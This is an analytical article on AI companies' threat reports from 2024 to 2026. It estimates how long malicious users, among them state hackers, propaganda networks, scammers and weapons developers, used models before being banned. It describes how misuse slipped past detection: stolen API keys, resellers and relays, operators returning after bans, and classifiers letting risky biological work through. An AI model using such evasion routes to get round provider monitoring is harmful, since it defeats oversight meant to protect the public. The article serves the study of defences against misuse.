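# How long malicious users had access to AI models before they were banned: the record in providers' threat reports, 2024 to 2026

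## What the threat reports are and which dates they contain

A threat report, or disruption report, is a public account by an AI company of people it has cut off for misusing its models. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft have all published such reports since February 2024. The misuse includes covert propaganda campaigns, investment and romance scams, malware development and espionage by government hackers. Case studies usually describe who the users probably were, what they asked the model to do, where the output went and how many people it reached. OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025).

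These reports are also the main public evidence of how long malicious users had access to a model before the company closed their accounts. Companies seldom state that figure, so readers mostly have to work it out from dates scattered through the text, and sometimes from dates that outsiders supply.

The companies' own staff write the reports. Six OpenAI employees signed the October 2025 report, while several of OpenAI's 2026 reports name only the company. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team and the Google Threat Intelligence Group write their companies' reports. So the company that bans a user also holds the logs, chooses the cases and decides which dates to publish. Outsiders can check the public side of an operation, such as its websites, posts and victims, but they cannot see when the user sent the first prompt.

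### How a case runs from signal to report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. The team learns of suspicious activity from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources (publicly available material). Investigators work out what the user was doing and how, and, where the evidence allows, who is behind the activity (attribution). The disruption step is the ban, after which the company uses its findings to improve its classifiers (programs that flag suspect requests), policies and product safeguards, and shares them with governments, partners and the public "when relevant".

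In practice, the steps don't always follow the order on the list. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions the ban before the attribution in its account of influence operations. So the time between suspicion and ban may or may not include the work of identifying the user.

In one case, a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude produce scripts, staff contracts and posts for a pro-Russian operation built around a local radio station. The investigative project INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic, which began an internal review, and the project's reporting also helped confirm who was involved. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence outfit that it believes Russian foreign intelligence has controlled since late 2023. It then removed the account and built automated detections for similar behaviour.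 The account of this case is detailed for a threat report, but it doesn't give dates for the tip, the start of the review or the ban.

Other cases start with a lead from another company or an automated flag. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam centre after a lead from WhatsApp (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). Myers, in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, describes an OpenAI operations centre, opened on 29 October 2026, where staff examine ChatGPT prompts that software has flagged as attempts to create false election material.

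An AI company can in principle spot an influence operation earlier than a social media site can. Anthropic points out that a social media site usually notices an operation once its content is circulating, whereas the planning and drafting may happen on Claude beforehand. Once the material has left the model, the company can no longer see it and relies on open-source research and other platforms' data. The company's logs therefore show when the misuse started, while the public traces begin some unknown time later.

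### Publication history

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 with a post on state-affiliated actors, and Microsoft published its own account the same month. OpenAI published a report on covert influence operations in May 2024 and further reports in October 2024 and in February, June and October 2025. Its next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), came out on 25 February 2026.

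From June 2026, each report covered only one or two operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, dated 10 June, covered two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. The report on the Cambodian scam centre followed on 31 July, and one on a Russian influence campaign on 25 August. The latest, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dated 8 October, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

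Google's series began in January 2025. Two recent instalments are Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (8 September 2026) and *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (16 November 2026). Besides Google's own bans, the September instalment draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, and on activity in cybercrime communities, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). Some of the attackers it describes may therefore never have held a Google account to close.

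Anthropic dates its earlier reports to March, August and November 2025. Its next large report gives only the month, September 2026, but a press article, *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026), shows that it was published by 10 September. The September report covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber operations to weapons development. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, which is one reason not to treat them as a representative sample.

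Microsoft's threat researchers also publish on the same actors. In July 2026 they described a method of theft and malware delivery that they called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later reported that a Russian espionage actor it had caught using Claude used the same method. Anthropic calls that actor GTG-20006, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for actors it has seen abusing AI.

Even a publication date can be off by a few days. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), a web page about one Russian operation, is dated 1 October 2025 and has a note that the case first appeared in the October 2025 report. But that report's landing page is dated 7 October.

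### The dates and the intervals between them

The life of a case has four dates that matter here, and sometimes a fifth.

- **Onset** is the first known use of the model for the operation. It can fall well after the day on which the user opened the account, since people may use a chatbot for ordinary purposes first.
- The **first signal** is the moment at which the company first had reason to suspect the account. Whatever produced it (an automated detector, an internal investigation, a tip, a public report) is the **trigger**.
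- The **ban** is the closing of the accounts the company knew about at the time.
- **Publication** is the day on which the public report appears.
- A **return** is the reappearance of a banned operator, on new accounts or with another company.

To see how the intervals fit together, suppose an operator first uses a model to write propaganda on 1 March. A detector flags one of the accounts on 20 April, investigators ban the operator's accounts on 2 May, and the company describes the case in a report on 10 September.

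| Interval | From | To | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Onset | First signal | 50 days |
| Response time | First signal | Ban | 12 days |
| Time in use | Onset | Ban | 62 days |
| Publication delay | Ban | Publication | 131 days |

Time in use is the sum of detection lag and response time. These have different causes, and the total alone doesn't show how long each lasted. In the invented case, the operator went unnoticed for 50 of the 62 days, so better detectors would have helped most. If the company had flagged the operator on 6 March and still imposed the ban on 2 May, the total would still be 62 days, but 57 of them would have passed after the company had grounds for suspicion.

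Publication delay affects when outsiders learn of an operation, but not how long the operator had access. In this example, outsiders first read about the operation 193 days after it began. When the company leaves out the date of the ban, estimates of the time in use also include publication delay.

Time in use is defined narrowly. It ends when the known accounts are banned, even if the operator had others that nobody had found. It covers only one company's models, though operators often use several. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use more than one model. If an operator returns after a ban, a new count starts. OpenAI first wrote about the Stop News operation in October 2024 and reported a further ban a year later. Counting both periods and the gap between them as one would overstate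 how long the operator had access to ChatGPT.

### Which dates the companies leave out

Few published cases include the dates needed to fill in the table above. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) is a detailed report on users in Russia who had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a website and a ranking of countries by sovereignty. OpenAI gives the month the website was registered (February 2025), the day its staff noted the site's list of supposed experts (17 July 2026) and the publication dates of the articles it sampled. But it says only that it "recently banned" the accounts, and gives no date for the onset, the first signal or the ban.

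The website dates cannot replace the missing ones. OpenAI found that its models had not produced the articles on the site, so an article's date is no evidence that anyone was using ChatGPT that day. One of the operators also wrote posts for a German-language Telegram channel, and that work could have started before the institute existed.

The reports often give only a vague date for the ban. In a report of 31 July, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted the Cambodian scam centre "earlier this year". The ban could therefore have come at any time from 1 January, and the publication delay could be anywhere from 0 to 211 days.

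A length of time given in a report may measure something other than how long a user had access. A **reporting period**, an **observation window** and a time in use are the easiest to confuse.

A reporting period is the span of months in which the disruptions in a report took place. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives its period as December 2025 to August 2026, and elsewhere refers to "the past eight months" and, for the cyber cases, "the past six months". These figures don't show how long any one user had access to Claude, but the period does give a range for the publication delay, the time between a ban and the report's publication. The report was published on 10 September, so the delay would be 283 days for a ban on 1 December and 10 days for a ban on 31 August. OpenAI's October 2025 report, by Nimmo and colleagues, drew on "the past quarter", which would make its delays shorter.

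Misuse can also begin before the reporting period. In one campaign in Anthropic's September report, Russian state media fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the country's September 2025 vote, but the earliest disruption in the report dates from December.

An observation window is the period of activity that the company chose to count or sample. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI reviewed 36 articles published between September 2025 and May 2026 and found that 34 were copies of work from elsewhere. The sample covers nine months, but the operators may have used ChatGPT for a shorter or longer time.

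Hacking cases are further complicated because attackers often use stolen API keys, which are credentials that let software call a model and bill the use to the key's owner. Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. A lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A third actor attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days.

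The first duration is how long one credential worked, and the last is how long one burst of attacks lasted. The ShinyHunters affiliates moved their existing attack work onto a victim's key once they had it, so the three weeks probably cover only part of their use of AI. The hacktivist's month is the closest to a measure of how long someone used the AI, though Anthropic dates it only to the spring of 2026.

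### Lower and upper bounds

When the exact dates are missing, a reader can still estimate a range for the time in use. The lower bound is the shortest interval consistent with the known dates, and the upper bound is the longest.

In a variant of the invented case, the company publishes neither the onset date nor the ban date, but its report gives three others: the operator opened the account on 1 March, the first post written by the model went online on 15 March, and one prompt dates from 28 April. The operator must have been using the model by 15 March and still had it on 28 April, so the time in use was at least 44 days. Use cannot have begun before the account was opened, and the ban cannot have come after the report was published on 10 September, so the time in use was at most 193 days. The true figure, 62 days, is much closer to the lower bound, because the upper bound also includes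 the 131 days between the ban and the report.

Real cases often supply only one of the two bounds. The Moldovan campaign has a lower bound. If Claude helped to write the claims before the September vote, and Anthropic closed the accounts in December at the earliest, the operators had access for at least two months, assuming they did not lose it in between. There is no upper bound, because neither date limits how early they began.

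The last public trace of an operation may also appear after the operators stopped using the model. In the Iranian case of October 2026, OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles that appeared in real news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators had used ChatGPT to edit articles and to draft the emails that pitched them to editors. An editor can run a piece weeks after it arrives, so an article from October 2026 does not prove that the operators still had ChatGPT that month. The first article is safer evidence, because if they used ChatGPT for it, they had started by July 2025 and possibly some time before.

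## Cases in which the provider says how long the misuse lasted

In some cases the provider states a duration, though it isn't always how long the model was in use. All the durations below come from Anthropic. For a study of AI-enabled attacks between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, but it gives a duration for only a handful of its published hacking cases.

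### From no use at all to ten days

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a case in which the time in use was zero. On 22 October 2024, North Korean hackers opened four Claude accounts. They were part of a campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters send software developers coding tests with malware hidden inside. Automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately. The hackers then abandoned the other two, never having sent a prompt from any of the four.

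These hackers were probably easier to catch than most because they used IP addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic doesn't say what set off the detector, but it could have found that link before the hackers sent a prompt. An attacker with no such history might well have sent at least one prompt before being banned. The bans did not stop the campaign, which has since compromised more than 140 victims worldwide by outside researchers' count. Anthropic published the case in August 2025, at least 283 days after the bans.

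The next longest case lasted about an hour. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described an account that a reseller used to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Anthropic's classifiers let the work through, partly because the research concerned weakening a virus. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm.

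The hour covers one customer's job. The relay as a whole exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude "in a matter of days", but that period covers one account's traffic. Neither period is a good measure of how long the customer or the reseller had access to Claude. The customer could have bought access through another relay before or afterwards, and the reseller probably wasn't new, since Anthropic traced the logins to proxies shared with an account farm it had already banned.

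GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection to mid-September 2025. Anthropic mapped the operation and banned the accounts it identified over roughly ten days, according to The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group*. The attackers had Claude carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people made decisions such as whether to exploit a weakness or remove data. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reported that the group targeted government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a small number of them.

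So the ten days are an upper limit on the response time, counted from detection. If Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, the first may have been closed well before the tenth day. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been using Claude before mid-September, so the detection lag and the total time in use are unknown. The publication delay can be estimated at between five and eight weeks, because the investigation ended around 25 September and the report was out by 17 November, when Qasim's article appeared.

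In another case, in May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed research would have made the virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic investigated the requester and found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. It finished the investigation and banned the associated accounts that same month, so the response took at most 30 days. The detection lag is again unknown, because the platform may have been running for a long time before the blocked request. The operator returned within days of the ban.

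### The dispute over verifying GTG-1002

Outside researchers objected that they could not verify what Anthropic described in its GTG-1002 report. One news story was headlined *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*.

They would normally look for a list of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as IP addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files. A company that suspects it was a target can search its own logs for these traces, and a match shows that the attacker was there and on which day. Security teams can also compare the traces with those of groups they already follow.

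Indicators would have settled only part of the argument, though. A match in a bank's logs could confirm that an intrusion took place in September 2025, but not that Claude did most of the work, that the attackers first used it on a certain day, or that the bans took ten days. Those facts are in Anthropic's records. Outsiders can use victims' logs only to check what happened between the first prompt and the ban (a later section covers cases dated this way).

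The September 2026 report is better in this respect because Anthropic publishes indicators for many of its cases. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, contrasted this practice with OpenAI's similar reports and wrote that security experts had largely applauded it. He also noted that Anthropic gave no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. Some of the indicators include a date. For example, Anthropic lists the address through which the operators of a network of deceptive dating apps routed their traffic, and says it saw that traffic in April 2026.

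Anthropic published no indicators for the biological cases. It also withheld the institutions, countries and specific agents, saying that the people involved are working scientists who could be harmed if identified. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the durations in those cases. When the report appeared, The National (2026) quoted an X user who repeated an old complaint, writing that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". An anonymous post is weak evidence about a report's quality, and the complaint is less true of many of the hacking cases than it was of GTG-1002.

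### From three weeks to a month

The ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One of them also used the key to work on an online shop for stolen card data.

The harm from the wider operation was much greater. Anthropic reports that the attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software company. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this happened during the three weeks. But three weeks was a long time for these attackers to hold a working key, because in one break-in they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

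It isn't clear why the misuse ended after three weeks. The attackers were using a customer's stolen key, so closing their own accounts would not have disabled it. Someone must have revoked the key, unless the attackers switched to another. Anthropic writes that it banned the affiliates' accounts and worked with the victims, but does not say what prompted it to act or when it saw the first signal. Misuse of a stolen key may also take longer to detect, because the activity appears under the legitimate owner's name.

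Another case lasted "several weeks". In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had been using Claude to help plan experiments on how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals. Viruses of this kind kill roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet pass easily from person to person, so a version that did would be extremely dangerous. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about study design, data analysis and writing up.

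This figure is close to the time in use because it covers the period in which the conversations took place, but its start and end are inexact. Anthropic says it bans the users it catches in such cases but gives no date for this ban, and the researcher may have kept working for a while after the discovery in May. The researcher began with Claude Sonnet 4 and switched to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated the older model, so the work must have started before the deprecation and continued after it.

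The project was at a very early stage. Anthropic's classifiers had restricted the researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic, assessing its own product, judged that these had given limited, mainly clerical help. But it also published troubling details, including signs that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

For two other biological cases, Anthropic gives the month of the ban, again May 2026, but not how long the misuse lasted. In one, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, which suggests at least three months of use unless the researcher drafted several reports at once. In both cases, Anthropic said the ban was for access from an unsupported region. The biological classifier had done little to impede the toxin work.

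GTG-2002 was a cybercriminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort the owners. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations "in just the last month", including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand and then wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

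That month is only the period over which victims were counted, and the criminal may have been using Claude for a good while before then. The report gives no date for the start of the misuse or for the ban. How Anthropic found the misuse has to be inferred from a different part of the report, where Anthropic describes finding another attacker through "ad hoc threat hunting", as it had "with the first case". That presumably means GTG-2002, the case that opens the report. Threat hunting is a search by analysts who have no alert to start from, so Anthropic's routine detectors had probably missed the activity, and the company did begin building a dedicated classifier for it afterwards.

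The September 2026 report gives many more periods of this kind, mostly in its section on illicit distillation, where rival labs collect Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests that the Chinese company Moonshot relayed to Claude over ten days, 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek over 14 days and more than 400,000 by Xiaomi over 20 days. For Zhipu, it counted more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June and more than 3.4 million over 17 days in June and July. Because these two periods differ in length, they can't both be how long Zhipu had access, and probably neither is.

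The month reported for the lone hacktivist, by contrast, covers the whole campaign. The attacker, GTG-50029, targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. From one of them, the attacker stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The attacker also built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

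Because the campaign ran on stolen keys, the attacker may never have had their own account to ban. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity, but doesn't say what prompted it to act. It also doesn't say whether the campaign ended after a month because of the disruption or because the attacker had finished.

GTG-2002 and GTG-50029, each apparently operated by one person, both did serious damage within about a month. A month can be enough for a dozen or more break-ins to steal data, though it would be brief for a propaganda operation that needs time to build an audience.

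### When the account is older than the misuse

Anthropic says when the work began in only one of the six weapons cases in its September 2026 report. In that case, a small team in Russia (GTG-27005), probably freelancers, set out to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic says they created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and started the drone operation in mid-May 2026.

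In between, as far as Anthropic could tell, they were ordinary customers. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found that eight had been used only for regular freelance work. Even the people behind the drone project had both civilian and military jobs.

If one of the accounts had been opened on 1 December 2025 and Anthropic had banned it on 31 August 2026, the last day of its reporting period, the account would have been 273 days old when it was banned. The weapons work began on or around 15 May, so the misuse would have lasted 108 days. Treating the account's age as the length of the misuse would give a figure about two and a half times the actual length, and would blame Anthropic for missing misuse during the 165 days before it began.

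Anthropic doesn't date the ban, so 108 days is an upper bound, and the true figure could be much lower. The team trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. The design would have let the drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic mentions no use in combat. It found the activity through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. It couldn't confirm the team's claims of funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies.

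The reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application had opened the relay account shortly before using it, but an operator with a new account isn't necessarily new.

### The longest runs

Misuse by GTG-5004, a ransomware seller in the United Kingdom, is easy to misdate for a different reason. In August 2025 Anthropic described the seller as active "since at least January 2025" and reproduced a sales post of 17 January. The seller offered ready-made ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays) for between $400 and $1,200. These dates show about seven months of activity, which is not necessarily how long the seller used Anthropic's models.

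But the January date comes from dark-web forums and shows only when the seller was advertising. Anthropic doesn't say when the seller first used Claude, though there is some reason to think it was early. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built working ransomware without AI assistance, so the seller probably used a model to build the product on sale in January. That model might have been Claude, or it might have been a competitor's, with Claude used for later versions. Anthropic saw the malware develop in stages, from basic encryption to more advanced methods of delivery, but did not date the stages.

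The end date is also uncertain. Anthropic banned the seller's account at some point before publication, and if it did so in the spring, the seller had access for less than the full seven months. There is no count of victims either. The seller's customers would have carried out any attacks, possibly long after the ban, since closing an account does not stop the use of ransomware that has already been sold.

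The longest duration that Anthropic states outright is nine months. Over that period, a Chinese hacking group used Claude for code, technical advice and analysis in nearly all phases of a campaign against Vietnamese targets. The group appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to collect intelligence.

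Anthropic says the campaign lasted nine months and describes Claude as part of it throughout, so nine months is a reasonable estimate of how long Claude was in use. Anthropic gives no start or end date, but its report came out in August 2025, so the campaign must have begun by the end of November 2024.

Analysts found this group through the same ad hoc hunting that found GTG-2002. Routine checks seem not to have caught it first, which is consistent with a long detection lag but doesn't prove one. Anthropic wrote that it added monitoring and shared intelligence with the authorities "after extensive analysis", and that analysis may have taken up part of the nine months. If the company watched the group for some weeks to learn its methods, those weeks count as response time rather than detection lag.

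Anthropic explicitly says that it banned the accounts of GTG-2002 and the ransomware seller, but it doesn't mention a ban in its account of the Vietnamese campaign. A ban is likely, given what the company does in other cases, but we can't assume that the nine months ended with one.

### Major hacking cases without a duration

Anthropic's September 2026 report doesn't give a duration for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor and one of the most serious cases in the report. Anthropic found that GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic describes the group's malware, its phishing platform and its use of AI agents to keep its tools working, but doesn't say when the group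 first used Claude, what raised suspicion or when the access ended.

The few time references in the case don't establish how long the group used Claude. The group spent "several days" taking apart the software of a stolen drone vision system, but that was only one task. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, so the group was using that method by then, though it's unclear whether Claude was already involved. If Anthropic banned the group during the reporting period, December 2025 to August 2026, the date of the ban is known to within nine months, but the use could have begun at any time before it. The operation probably lasted longer than a few days, since it involved several families of malware and intrusions on at least two continents.

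OpenAI also did not say when the misuse began, when it first saw signs of it, or when it banned the users in two malware cases from 2025. Its June report described a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to work on Windows malware that OpenAI called ScopeCreep. The October report by Nimmo and colleagues covered a Russian-speaking group that was also developing malware. In the ScopeCreep case, we know only that the ban came by the time the report was published. The October report drew on the previous quarter, so OpenAI probably banned the group between July and early October 2025, but how long its members had been using ChatGPT by then is unknown.

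## Influence operations dated by their posts, websites and target events

Outsiders can date influence operations more easily than most hacking, because the operators have to publish something, and anyone can look up when a post went online or a website was registered. For most of the operations below, the provider gives neither a start date nor the day of the ban, so these public traces are often the only dates available.

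### What each kind of trace proves

The most useful evidence is a published post whose text matches something the model wrote. The operator must have been using the model by the day the post appeared. Only the provider can make the match, because nobody else holds the model's output. A matched post doesn't show when the use began, which could have been a day or a year earlier.

A domain registration shows when someone reserved a web address, but on its own it is not evidence that anyone used a model. The operators may have planned the site with a chatbot before registering it, or written everything by hand for months afterwards. None of the articles on the Burke Institute's site came from OpenAI's models. The creation date of a social media account has the same weakness, but it does establish the earliest possible date for the account's posts.

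A target event can suggest the earliest or latest date for a post. Comments about an arrest must come after the arrest, and smears meant to sway an election normally come before polling day. A future election doesn't narrow the date much. For example, one Kenyan operator whom Anthropic removed was already writing about the 2027 vote.

Public traces show less clearly when the misuse stopped, because social media accounts can keep posting after their operators lose access to the chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI banned a small network of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that had written posts attacking the Philippine president and Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists, an operation it called Nine—emdash Line. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of the same network on X and published an article about it on 25 August 2025. Nimmo and colleagues note that this part of the network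 had kept operating after the ban. If the network was already running without ChatGPT when Philstar found it, the ban came before 25 August, at least 43 days before OpenAI published the case on 7 October. Outsiders can seldom work out the latest possible date for a ban like this.

### Seventy news sites run by one agency

GTG-54002 is the case with the most public dates. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with a focus on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, sometimes slanting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The sites had matching X accounts, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted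 comments to spread the articles. Anthropic believes the agency was selling influence to clients but couldn't confirm who they were.

The operators registered the domains within a ten-week period in mid-2025 and created most of the fake commenting accounts in June and July. On 11 September, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a sign that they were coordinated.

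Anthropic doesn't give the date of the ban. If the ban fell in the reporting period (1 December 2025 to 31 August 2026), it came between 81 and 354 days after 11 September 2025.

This range doesn't measure how long the operators used Claude, because nothing suggests that they first used it on 11 September. Claude was probably producing articles by then, although Anthropic doesn't say that it matched those articles to Claude's output. The operators could have been using it since they began to build the sites. If they started using it on 1 June 2025, which is only a guess, the time in use would be between 183 and 456 days. They may have started later, once the sites were ready, or earlier, by testing it on other work in the spring.

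It is also unclear what happened on 11 September. Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025". This could mean that its staff first spotted the pattern that day. If so, the 81 to 354 days are response time, and Anthropic knew about the network for that long before closing the account. It could also mean that the articles came out that day and investigators noticed the pattern later, while going back through the sites' output.

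The second reading seems more likely, because Anthropic says it found the account through its continuing investigations into influence operations in the region and presents the case as an early disruption. But the wording allows both readings, and they give very different estimates of how quickly the company acted.

The number of articles doesn't narrow the range either. The sites averaged about 127 articles each, which a site could publish in nine weeks at two a day. An automated system could publish them faster.

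### A date inside a web address

In GTG-24015, Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news into Russian articles for Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American readers. An employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions, tickers and voiceover scripts for live television. The fourth account supplied Sputnik Africa, and Anthropic says little about it beyond noting that one post on the outlet's X account matched Claude's text exactly.

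Anthropic doesn't date that post but gives its web address, which ends in the number 2027706409727492278. X bases part of each such number on the milliseconds elapsed since a moment in November 2010, so the time of posting can be calculated from it.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Number in the post's address | 2,027,706,409,727,492,278 |
| Divide by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22) and drop the remainder | 483,442,881,042 |
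| Add 1,288,834,974,657, the starting point of X's clock | 1,772,277,855,699 |
| Read the result as milliseconds since 1 January 1970 | 28 February 2026, 11:24:15 UTC |

Multiplying back confirms the division: 483,442,881,042 times 4,194,304 falls short of the original number by 1,507,510, which is less than one divisor.

Another post provides a check on the formula. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the full text of its February report, links to a post by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. OpenAI found that a hostile account had replied to this post between 13 and 17 January 2025. The formula converts the number in the post's address, 1877571232079413487, to 10 January 2025, three days before the first of those replies. That gap is plausible, though this check could miss an error of a few days.

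The person supplying Sputnik Africa was using Claude by 28 February 2026. News copy is usually published soon after it is written, so the account was probably still open that day. If so, the ban came at most 184 days later, by 31 August. It is not known how much earlier the use began.

The former Sputnik Moldova editor spread the false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The two-month minimum for that campaign assumes that Claude helped with the claims, which Anthropic does not say outright. There is no usable date for the Spanish-language contractor or the television employee.

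The dates of the September election and the February post belong to different accounts, so they don't show that the operation used Claude for at least five months, or that any one user had access for all of that time.

The age of the outlets doesn't show when the use began either. Anthropic says that all four users added Claude to newsrooms that were already running, so even years of Sputnik posts could predate the use of Claude.

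### Malaysia, Sudan, Iran and the Central African Republic

Anthropic traced GTG-84005 to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics and sold access to it. The platform profiled voters in all 222 constituencies and managed about a thousand fake X accounts. It also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, whose domain the operators registered on 10 May 2026.

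This registration is more informative than most because Claude rewrote the site's articles. The operators very probably still had access when the site began publishing, so the ban came at most 113 days after 10 May. That limits only how long Claude could have supplied the site. The voter profiles and fake accounts seem to have taken a lot of work, and some of it may well have preceded the domain's registration.

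GTG-84002 was a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. Anthropic links it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A single user ran it through Claude, loading the same file of instructions in hundreds of sessions. That suggests sustained use, but it could have taken weeks or a year. The only dated evidence is a burst of near-identical graphics about Sudan that X accounts posted on 4 June 2026, and Anthropic doesn't say that Claude had any part in them. If the user still had access on 4 June, the ban followed within 88 days.

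The same user had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The session could have provided a second date, since the testimony had to be written before it was delivered, but Anthropic's account is inconsistent. In its summary of trends, Anthropic mentions testimony delivered in a live session, while in the case study it says only that delivery was the aim and that it can't confirm the testimony reached its audience.

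Events give a little evidence of when people used GTG-34001, a group of three accounts that belonged to people working in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies. The user of one account attributed false claims to Western research institutes in a campaign about the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, so that account was probably in use in 2026. The user of another produced plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader, but officials could draw up such plans well before a death, so the funeral doesn't show when the account was in use.

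GTG-04001 is the pro-Russian operation in Bangui that Anthropic found after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up the operation's radio station in 2017, before Anthropic existed, so the station is much older than the misuse. The operation broadcast material daily on FM radio, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated it. A recording that matched one of Claude's scripts would have dated the use to a particular day, but Anthropic publishes no such match.

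### OpenAI's dated prompts

OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, covered five: the Russian operations Bad Grammar and Doppelganger, the Chinese network Spamouflage, the Iranian outlet International Union of Virtual Media, and an operation by the Israeli firm STOIC.

Spamouflage shows why the age of an operation is a poor guide to how long its members have used a model. In August 2023, Meta attributed the network to people in Chinese law enforcement. In May 2024, OpenAI linked it to a website that published personal information about dissidents. In the February 2026 report, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement described the same website in prompts as the work of "cyber special operations" teams. The campaigns this user described went back to at least 2023, but the user had not necessarily been on ChatGPT since then.

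OpenAI gives approximate dates for two requests by this user, which is unusual. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

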